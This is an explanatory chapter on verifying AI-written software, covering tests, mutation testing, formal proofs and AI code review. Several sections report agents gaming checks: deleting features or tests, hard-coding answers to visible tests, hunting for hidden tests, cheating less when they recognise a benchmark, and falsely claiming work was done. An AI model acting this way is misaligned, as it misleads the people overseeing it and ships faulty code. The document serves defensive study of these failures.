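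Many project instructions never become automated checks. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from real files, and their method produced an accepted script for 4,123 of them, or 28%. Some of the rest were too vague, and others, such as "run the linter", leave no trace in the finished files (though CI can run the linter). Of the instructions that seemed checkable, the method produced scripts for 73% of those about architecture and 49% of those about security. A comparison cited in *Checkstyle+* (2025) found that linters were more reliable than language models for formatting and other programmable rules, but language models did better when a rule depended on context.

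According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, neither kind of tool reliably detects when an agent has misdiagnosed a bug, misunderstood the request or added a feature nobody needs. Automated checks also can't enforce a decision the team never made, such as whether "erase" includes backups.

### Agents that satisfy or weaken a check

An agent can remove a violation by removing the feature that contains it. In Wynter's experiment, the large model did this in 44 of 125 attempts when it worked alone. When it was given the checker's findings, it still did so in 17, but this fell to zero once the checker also reported deleted files. Other workarounds remained. One agent emptied a file instead of deleting it. In two Python pull requests, agents fixed a forbidden import by deleting the validation code that needed it and keeping the rest of the file. Each new check of this sort blocks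 one workaround, so it is worth checking separately whether the feature still works.

Agents can also change the check. The program that protects the notes table is in the same repository as the code, so an agent told to make CI pass could add app/restore.py to the program's exceptions. It could do this without bad intent, just as the recycle-bin agent had no bad intent when it rewrote a failing test. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

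For this reason, the agent should not be able to change the checks. Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only. Banning the agent from editing certain files may not be enough by itself, since it can also write to them with a shell command. CI should therefore take its checks from a protected branch or a separate repository, and ignore any copy in the proposed change. The agent's account also must not have permission to change CI settings or approve its own work.

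An agent that runs into a badly worded rule can still propose a correction for a person to approve. These corrections are usually short, and each one affects every later change to the codebase, so they deserve careful reading. At OpenAI, Codex wrote the linters and the CI configuration and often merged its own pull requests. Lopopolo doesn't describe any separate protection for the checks, so it's unclear from the account whether they stayed as strict as the engineers intended.

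An agent can still bypass read-only checks. Most linters let a comment turn off a rule for a single line, and the agent can add such a comment to the product code it has to edit. CI can prevent this by rejecting any new one until a person approves it.

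## What passing tests do and do not show

Preventing an agent from editing the tests stops it from weakening them, but the tests can still be wrong. When a change passes, the developer learns that the program gave the expected results for the tested inputs. How much more the developer can conclude depends on where the expected results came from and which inputs were not tested.

### The test oracle problem

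A test oracle determines whether a result is correct, and it is usually an expected value written into the test. A machine can produce millions of inputs, but finding the right result for each one requires knowing what the program is supposed to do, a difficulty known as the test oracle problem. Sometimes an older version of the program can supply the answers. For a new feature such as the recycle bin, the right answers exist only in the specification or in someone's head.

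If one person writes the code and another writes the tests, a misunderstanding by either will often make a test fail. That protection mostly disappears when one agent writes both. Suppose a team wants deleted notes erased 30 days after deletion, but the agent takes "erase after 30 days" to mean 30 days after the last edit. It writes the nightly job that way, then tests that the job erases a deleted note last edited 31 days ago. The test passes, but a user who deletes a note last edited two months ago loses it that night.

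Suppose an agent misreads 50 of a project's 1,000 rules. If it also writes the tests, all 50 resulting errors could pass. If somebody else writes the tests and independently misreads 5% of the rules, both will misread only 2.5 of the same rules on average, and an error will pass only if they misread the rule in the same way. Real misreadings are not independent, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead everyone, so having a separate test author helps less than in this example. It probably helps even less if that author is another agent using the same model.

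Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite research in which incorrect code in the prompt made a model's tests less accurate and less likely to find bugs. Writing the tests from the specification before any code exists avoids that influence, although a misread specification will still affect both the tests and the code.

### Examples, properties and hidden scenarios

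An example test checks one case. Suppose the agent moves deleted notes into a separate bin, using this code:

```python
def delete(note):
    del notes[note.id]
    trash[note.title] = note

def restore(note, user):
    if user != note.owner:
        raise PermissionError
    found = trash.pop(note.title)
    notes[found.id] = found
    return found
```

The agent writes two example tests. In one, Ana deletes a note called "Dentist" and restores it. In the other, Ben tries to restore Ana's note and the service blocks him. Both pass, and this time the owner check is there. But the code stores deleted notes by title, so the bin can hold only one note called "Dentist". If Ana deletes hers and Ben then deletes a note of his own with the same title, Ben's replaces Ana's. When Ana presses "restore", she gets Ben's private note, and her own is gone.

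A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates inputs to try to break it. The property here is that deleting and then restoring a note returns the same note to the same owner, whatever else is in the bin:

```python
@given(title_a=sampled_from(TITLES), title_b=sampled_from(TITLES))
def test_restore_returns_the_same_note(title_a, title_b):
    a = create("Ana", title_a, "Tuesday, 3 pm")
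    b = create("Ben", title_b, "Bring the X-rays")
    delete(a)
    delete(b)
    assert restore(a, "Ana") == a
    assert restore(b, "Ben") == b
```

The first line makes the library pick both titles from a list. Whenever the two titles match, Ana's restore returns Ben's note and the test fails. If the list has 20 titles and the library picks at random, the titles match in one run out of 20 on average, so 100 runs have a 99.4% chance of exposing the fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Random ten-letter titles would almost never match, so the faulty program would pass. Reviewers of a property-based test should therefore check how it generates inputs as well as the rule it tests.

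Properties make the oracle problem easier because nobody has to work out an expected value for each input. In this test, the note as it was before deletion serves as the expected value. But a property covers only one aspect of correct behaviour. If "delete" left every note where it was and "restore" returned it, the program would still satisfy this property. The team needs a second property, such as one requiring that a deleted note never appears in search results.

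A hidden scenario is a test that the agent cannot read, so the agent cannot tailor its code to pass it. Such a scenario usually describes a realistic sequence of actions, such as two people deleting notes with the same title and each restoring their own. The software company StrongDM has built its development process around these scenarios.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used hidden tests to measure how much visible tests can overstate an agent's work. Agents wrote 30 programs, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test covered one feature. The hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements beyond the specification. The measure of overstatement was the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

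Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. One database program passed 100% of them but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. The agent had written separate code for each type of query, and that code failed when a query combined types. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, but size alone predicted the gap only loosely.

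Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing the intended job. But on inspection, they found few deliberate exploits and many programs whose parts didn't work together, so the study is better evidence about the tests than about the agents' honesty. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the models in the study, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the best available.

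When the researchers showed the agents additional tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler grew by 25 points. More tests seem to help when the agent could have done the work but had no indication that it was necessary.

Hidden scenarios also have to be stored where the agent's account can't open them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answers anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some searched the file system for hidden tests. A folder called "hidden" in the same repository would be little protection. The scenarios also lose value if the agent receives a detailed report after each failure, since it can gradually fit its code to the reports.

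### Measuring a test suite by inserting faults

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests can detect faults in code. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as 30 changed to 31, a reversed comparison or a missing line. The tool then runs all the tests on each mutant. A mutant counts as detected if any test fails.

The mutation score is the share of mutants detected, so a suite that detects 31 of 40 scores 77.5%. The nine undetected mutants are often more useful than the score. For example, a tool could remove the line in the restore function that puts the note back among the user's notes. Both example tests and the property-based test would still pass, because they check only what the function returns. A user would press "restore" and the note would never reappear. A test that checks for the note after the restore would detect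 this mutant.

Some undetected mutants are harmless because the edit doesn't change what the program does. If four of the nine are harmless, the suite has detected 31 of the 36 real faults, or 86%. Forty mutants is also a small sample. If the tool picked them at random from all the small edits it could make, the suite's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 88%.

Mutation testing treats the current program as the reference and measures how well the tests detect departures from it, so a score of 77.5% doesn't mean that 77.5% of the program is correct. If the nightly job counts from the wrong date and the tests expect that same date, the suite can score 100%. A tool also can't remove an owner check that was never there, so a missing check doesn't lower the score. Nor does the score mean that the tests will catch 77.5% of real faults, since agents also make mistakes that look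 nothing like a one-line edit. A low score is good evidence that the tests are weak, but a high score shows only that they are sensitive to the faults the tool inserted.

### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' judgement in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each one or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

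The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for inconsistency between reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test results, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

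Some of the rejected changes broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover.

The agents were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had a single attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR says that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The tasks were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half is out of date as an estimate for current agents. The distinction between passing tests and being acceptable still holds, because a better model doesn't make the tests cover more.

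OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Contamination probably doesn't explain METR's result, because a model that remembered the official fix should have written changes that maintainers liked more.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from real pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check a specific change. METR found this problem in one of the 27 tasks for which maintainers reviewed changes that had failed. A developer who assumes every failure is a fault in the code may tell an agent to change code that was already right.

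### Agents that special-case or alter tests

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can pass tests without doing the work. Test-oracle tampering means changing the oracle, for example by editing an expected value or skipping a test. Visible-test overfitting means writing code that works specifically for the tests the agent can see.

In an extreme case of overfitting from Zhao and colleagues' study, an agent was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that recognised each test and looked up its result. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden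 ones, but the software managing the run kept the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

How often agents do such things depends heavily on the task:

- **Real sessions.** Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. One agent deleted a failing test that it could not convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.
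- **Impossible tasks.** *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on coding problems with no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%.
- **Training.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task. In the coding environments that recent models had in common, every model made such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of training episodes. Cheating that actually earned a reward was far rarer, at about 0.06% for the new model and 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier ones.

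The training figures do not include special-casing, and another Claude model did the counting, so they leave out any cheating that it missed.

Newer models seem to cheat less. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) describes a report that reached this conclusion about the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured average cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 30% for the next best model on a benchmark that tempts agents to take shortcuts.

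But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. If the result holds more widely, cheating rates measured in recognisable tests will underestimate cheating in ordinary work.

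The high rates on impossible tasks suggest that a wrong or overly strict test is a risk, because an agent that can't pass it honestly can only pass it by cheating. Telling the agent to stop and report a test it believes is wrong gives it another option. Reviewers can also search each change for deleted or skipped tests, new expected values, and product code that mentions a test's exact input.

### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

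Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which oversight had to rely mostly on tests and other checks. The operator of a healthcare platform, who had no formal training in software engineering, built the platform with coding agents. It supported note-taking, scheduling and payroll at a healthcare practice, and also handled access control, backups and audits. The researchers interviewed the operator in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records where they could.

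At the start of each session, the main coding agent reread the project's rulebook, its task lists and its stored instructions for recurring jobs. The operator described the feature she wanted, then approved or revised the agent's approach. Once the code passed the project's tests, a separate agent reviewed it without seeing the conversation that produced it. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the platform where the operator could try it. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the agents could not access live data.

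She could also order wider audits by newly started agents. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any of them the others' answers. When she confirmed a fault, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar ones elsewhere and record any lesson for later sessions. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Her project deliberately recreated particular failures to confirm that the tests caught them, which is the same idea as mutation testing.

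Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with 84 items from four outside sources: two OWASP lists of security risks, a list of common software weaknesses, and US health-privacy rules. They found that the checks covered 69 of the items (82.1%), although nobody had consulted these sources when building the checks. That is impressive for an operator without training, but the models had probably learned from the same public guidance. The checks did not cover the other 15 items, and an item counted as covered if it had a relevant check, whether or not that check worked.

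Several of the checks did not work. Some backup monitors checked only that intermediate steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it would show 100% if 90 of 100 checks passed and the other 10 returned nothing. In the most serious incident, a monitor flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly started an automated repair, which disrupted the platform.

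Staging worked well for things the operator could see, such as a page or a form. The clearest failures involved things she could judge only from other software's reports. Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from the incidents, and each can be turned into a question about any check. The table applies these questions to a check on the note-taking service's nightly erasure job.

| Question | Applied to the erasure job |
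|---|---|
| Does the check observe the intended outcome or a convenient substitute? | A log entry that says "job finished" doesn't show that the notes are gone. The check should look for them in the database. |
| Is there evidence that the check ran? | It should record the time and the number of notes it examined. |
| Do missing or empty results stay visible? | A night with no result should count as a failure. |
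| Could a wrong result immediately cause harm? | The check should alert a person and never erase notes itself. |

An agent's claim that it ran a check is poor evidence that it did. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. The agent left some files unopened in two-thirds of the runs, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user.

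The case involves one operator and one platform, and nobody ran the same project under a different workflow, so it can't show that the workflow reduced defects or that the platform was secure or met its legal obligations. The operator helped create the controls she described and may have judged them too kindly. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots. Faults that nobody noticed are not in the records. The study is good evidence that checks can fail in these ways, but it doesn't show how often they do.

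### Which tests to read before the code

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that people should review test cases and take full responsibility for them. If the tests captured exactly what the product manager or designer wanted, the developer said, the team could treat the code as "a complete black box". Few test suites are likely to be that complete, since maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes for reasons the tests did not cover. The developer's first point is still sound, because a wrong expected value can make every later result misleading.

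Reading every test would take up much of the time the tests are supposed to save. Suppose a change comes with 60 tests of ten lines each, and eight of them cover rules that matter to users. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need two hours to read all 60 tests, but only 16 minutes to read those eight.

The first tests to read are the ones the agent has deleted, skipped or given a new expected value. In the original recycle-bin change, this is the old deletion test, which the agent rewrote. Tests of rules that the agent could only have learned from people come next, especially where a mistake would expose private data or destroy something. For the note-taking service, these cover who can restore a note, when the 30 days begin and whether "erase" includes backups. Checks that can trigger an action on the live system are also worth reading early, and so are properties, because a few lines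 can cover thousands of cases. Tests of formatting or small internal functions can usually wait.

Reading these tests before the code helps, because a reader who has just followed the agent's reasoning is more likely to accept its interpretation. For each test, the reader can cover the expected value, work out the answer from the specification, and compare the two. A reader who does this with the erasure test will expect a two-month-old note deleted yesterday to still be in the bin, and will see that the agent expected it to be gone.

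## Proving code correct by machine

Even a property-based test tries only the inputs that its library generates. Formal verification covers every input by proving mathematically that the code satisfies a formal statement of what it must do, written in a language that leaves no room for interpretation. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. People have to trust the checker, which is small enough for experts to examine closely, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

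A proof can cover infinitely many inputs in a few steps. Suppose a program sorts a list by taking the items one at a time and inserting each into its place in a new list. The new list starts empty, and an empty list is in order. Inserting an item in the right place keeps an ordered list in order. Those two facts prove that the output is in order, however long the input is.

### Why people still have to read the statement

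A specification of sorting must say more than "the output is in order." A program that returns an empty list for every input meets that requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The checker would accept a proof that the program meets it. The table shows which outputs stronger specifications still allow when the input is 3, 1, 3.

| Statement | A wrong output that satisfies it |
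|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order, as long as the input, and the same values occur in both | 1, 1, 3 |
| It is in order, and each value appears as often as in the input | None |

In Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs, the last version looks like this:

```lean
theorem sort_correct (input : List Nat) :
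    (sort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧
    ∀ x, (sort input).count x = input.count x
```

The second line requires each item to be no larger than any item after it. The third requires every value x to appear as often in the output as in the input.

The recycle bin's owner rule has the same problem. "If a restore succeeds, the user owns the note" is false for the code with the missing owner check, so that code has no valid proof and can't pass the check. But a restore function that rejects every request also satisfies the statement, so the team needs a second statement, that the owner's request succeeds whenever the note is in the bin.

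People don't need to read the proof, because any proof the checker accepts will do. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense while writing a proof, since the checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again. But the checker won't catch a mistake in the statement being proved. The agent must also be prevented from weakening that statement or adding assumptions, because anything can be proved from a false assumption.

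### Anthropic's project with Theorem

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes.

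Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already runs such tests on these libraries.

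EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes one property, which covers a single test program compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of a stored text) or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

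The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reported that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. One person reading 300 lines an hour would need 600,000 hours to read them, or roughly 300 working years.

Attempting a proof also exposes bugs, because a program that can crash can't be proved crash-free. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to patch the code before proving it, the guarantee applies only to the patched version.

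Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 named authors had worked on it full time, that would be about one person-year, compared with 20 for seL4. But this comparison overstates the new project's advantage, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that programs don't crash. Such a proof would hold even for an XML reader that returned an empty document for every file. The project did include some stronger results, such as a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

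### How often models get the statement wrong

In May 2026, *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competition problems in the programming language Rust. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, correct specifications for 57.2% and successful proofs for 13.8%. It completed all three steps in sequence for 6.8%. Anthropic's project suggests that the figure for proofs is already out of date. The figure for specifications matters more to a human reviewer, since the proof checker can't catch errors in the specification.

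Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, examined the specifications that models write for code that may be wrong. They used 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received each problem and program, with no indication of whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A tool then tried to prove automatically that the program satisfied the specification. A specification that is faithful to the problem should let a correct program pass and make a wrong one fail.

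| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong programs given a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 24.3% |

With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 of the 159 programs that passed were wrong (21%). With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, more wrong programs passed than correct ones. Wrong programs would make up a much smaller share of those that passed in a codebase where most of the code is right. If 5% of programs were wrong, fewer than 1% of those that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications would be wrong. But three-quarters of the correct programs would still fail, because the specification was malformed or the tool couldn't complete the proof, and someone would have to find out why.

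Some of the specifications that let wrong programs pass were too weak, like "the output is in order". More often, the model had read the faulty code and specified what that code did. An agent would make this mistake if it read the nightly erasure job and specified that notes disappear 30 days after their last edit. The researchers asked the models to work out the expected behaviour from the problem alone before using the code, but this barely helped. Across the three models, the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose from 676 to 680 out of 2,709.

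Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current agents probably do better. They classified the specifications by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement. It could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so the true share that are faithful may be well above 26%. Still, the study is good evidence that a successful proof gives little assurance when the same model wrote the specification after reading the code.

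### What a proof leaves out

A program can satisfy every statement its developers wrote and still break a rule that nobody wrote down, such as the company's promise about backups. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that such logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Even the complete definition of sorting sets no limit on how long the program may take. It also leaves the order of ties open, so if the service sorts notes by title, two notes called "Dentist" could swap places every time the page loads.

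Proofs also depend on an assumed environment. Claude's no-crash proofs assume a program with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux and the RISC-V processor. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks the proofs don't cover. The proofs also don't carry over to the x86 processors used in most of the world's servers, because a compiler produces different machine code for them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first proof covering a complete Linux process on x86.

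Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. This matters because compilers can have bugs. Rust, for example, is supposed to guarantee that ordinary code never accesses invalid memory. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that when Anthropic asked Claude to prove this, Claude instead found a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. A proof about Rust source code that relied on the guarantee would have missed the problem.

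The rest of the system may have no proof. Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, and a library can have others. In the note-taking service, an administrator's script could still change the database directly even if the restore function were proved correct. A proof also cannot establish that users will find the "restore" button or understand that the bin empties automatically.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification. But hearing that someone has verified a system gives him little confidence, partly because people mean such different things by "formally verified". A claim is more useful if it specifies what was proved, which part of the system the proof covers and what assumptions it relies on.

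### Whether specification becomes the main human task

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise, but Succinct, a cryptography company, reports a similar experience. Succinct had Claude formalise the theorems of one of its papers, and found that writing the trusted base (the definitions and statements that the proofs rest on) was harder than writing the proofs (*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*).

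Proving code correct by machine could save a lot of reading time. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* describes a customer that deployed 16,000 lines of generated code without reviewing it by hand. The customer relied on an executable specification of a few hundred lines and on automatic checks that the code behaved the same way. However, somebody had to make sure that the specification correctly condensed a 1,500-page document. The case is also a company's success story and includes no count of the faults that got through.

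An older program can sometimes supply the specification, just as it can supply the expected results for tests, so people don't always have to write it. Theorem's *lf-lean* (2026) describes a system that derives from each piece of Rocq code a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. With this system, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook with about two person-days of human work. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years. Fuzz tests played a similar role in the Anthropic project. But new features have no older program to supply a specification, and a specification taken from old code preserves that code's mistakes.

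The claim is therefore most convincing for new behaviour that people can state briefly. In Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the main property of a blockchain design fits in one sentence: any transaction the system accepts must be able to pay at least its fees. Proving it took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less capable. Few people could state as briefly what makes a settings page good, so design and usability will still need human attention however easy proofs become. Models can also draft the formal statements, but people would then mostly be reviewing them and would be as tempted to skim them as any other document.

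### Checking a specification

A reviewer can test a specification before any code exists, using examples it must accept or reject. Given the input [3, 1, 3], a sorting specification should accept the output [1, 3, 3] and reject the empty list, [0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 3]. A specification that accepts a wrong output is too weak, and one that rejects the right output is too strict or wrong. Wang and colleagues used the same idea with up to 40 test cases per program, favouring those that the faulty program got wrong. For the owner rule, the specification should reject an example where a stranger's request succeeds and one where the service refuses an owner's request.

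Reviewers can also test a specification by asking an agent for a program that satisfies it while doing as little as possible. If the agent can prove the specification for a function that always returns nothing or rejects every input, the specification is missing a requirement.

When a proof depends on a formal model of existing software, **comparing the model with the software** can reveal mistakes in the model. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to accept the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering 16% of CPython, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. Like other tests, these comparisons can miss mistakes that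 appear only on untested inputs.

Someone who knows the requirements still has to read the formal statement. Succinct's reviewers put each theorem in English beside its Lean version, which made differences in meaning much easier to see. They could leave the proofs to the checker. A reviewer should also read the list of axioms, which Lean can print for any theorem, because a proof assumes these without proving them. If an agent has added "every user owns every note" as an axiom, the proof of the owner rule will pass even though the restore function never checks who is asking.

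## AI models as reviewers of AI-written code

Most code isn't proved correct, and tests and linters can miss faults such as a function that restores a note without checking who owns it. Many teams now have a review agent look for such faults before a person does, or instead of one. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey in which 47% of engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and 325 of its 377 respondents completed it. While 74% said they always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, this check doesn't catch the faults that the reviewer misses. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, so few would know how many defects escape.

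### How a review agent works

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a service in which several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks every suspected fault against what the code actually does and discards false positives. The service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each as a comment on the line it concerns.

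In the recycle-bin change, one agent might notice that the restore function checks only that the user is logged in. This is a fault only if no other code checks ownership, so the agent has to find every place that calls the function. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't do that. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code.

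A team can add its own rules. Anthropic's service reads the project's general instruction file but labels breaches of it as minor by default. A team that cares about the owner rule should therefore put that rule in the separate file of review instructions and say there that a breach is serious.

The AI reviewer's findings don't approve or block a change. The change's author decides which ones to fix, often with a coding agent's help, and a person still decides whether to merge. A review that crashes or times out doesn't block the change either, so a team that treats a lack of findings as approval could merge unreviewed code. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, found a similar problem in their own software, which recorded a review as completed even when the reviewer had received only 1% of its input, as long as the reply looked like a clean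 verdict.

On average, a review by Anthropic's service takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Repeating the review after every correction multiplies the cost, and a change may need many rounds. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one change to Claude Code went through more than fifty review rounds overnight.

### How many known bugs review agents find

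In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents review code well enough for software to be produced with little or no human supervision. They built CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Of these tasks, 1,000 came from 98 public GitHub projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company.

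Half of the public tasks use bugs that a human reviewer pointed out before the merge and the author then fixed. The other half use bugs that people reported after the merge. For those, the researchers used the project's history to find the change that had introduced the lines the fix later altered. A language model filtered out style comments, vague reports and wrongly traced changes. The researchers checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

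For each task, the agent received the change, its title and description, and the codebase as it stood at the time. It was not told that the change contained a bug. It wrote a list of findings, most severe first, and three AI judges voted on whether any finding identified the known bug. The table gives results for three of the ten models on the public tasks.

| Model | Bugs found before merge | Bugs found after merge | Average | Findings per review |
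|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 |

A bug counts as found in these percentages if it was among the agent's first five findings. The best result rose by 24 percentage points in five months, from Claude Opus 4.6's in February 2026 to Opus 5's in July. Stronger models have appeared since. But the percentages are shares of the bugs that people eventually found, and nobody knows how many others remain in the same code.

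Agents did up to 25.5% worse on the private codebases than on the public projects. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Another part may be due to models having seen some of the public projects' fixes in training, since those changes date from 2015 to 2026. A company would therefore learn more about how well a review agent works on its own code by repeating the method there than from the public score.

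Across the frontier models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent three-quarters of their turns reading and searching, and about 8% running code. A reviewer who only reads code can easily assume it does what it appears to do, though a test run would not expose every bug.

In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the change description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. The recycle-bin agent could cause the same mistake as in the Selenium task by writing "only the owner can restore a note" above a function that lets anyone do so.

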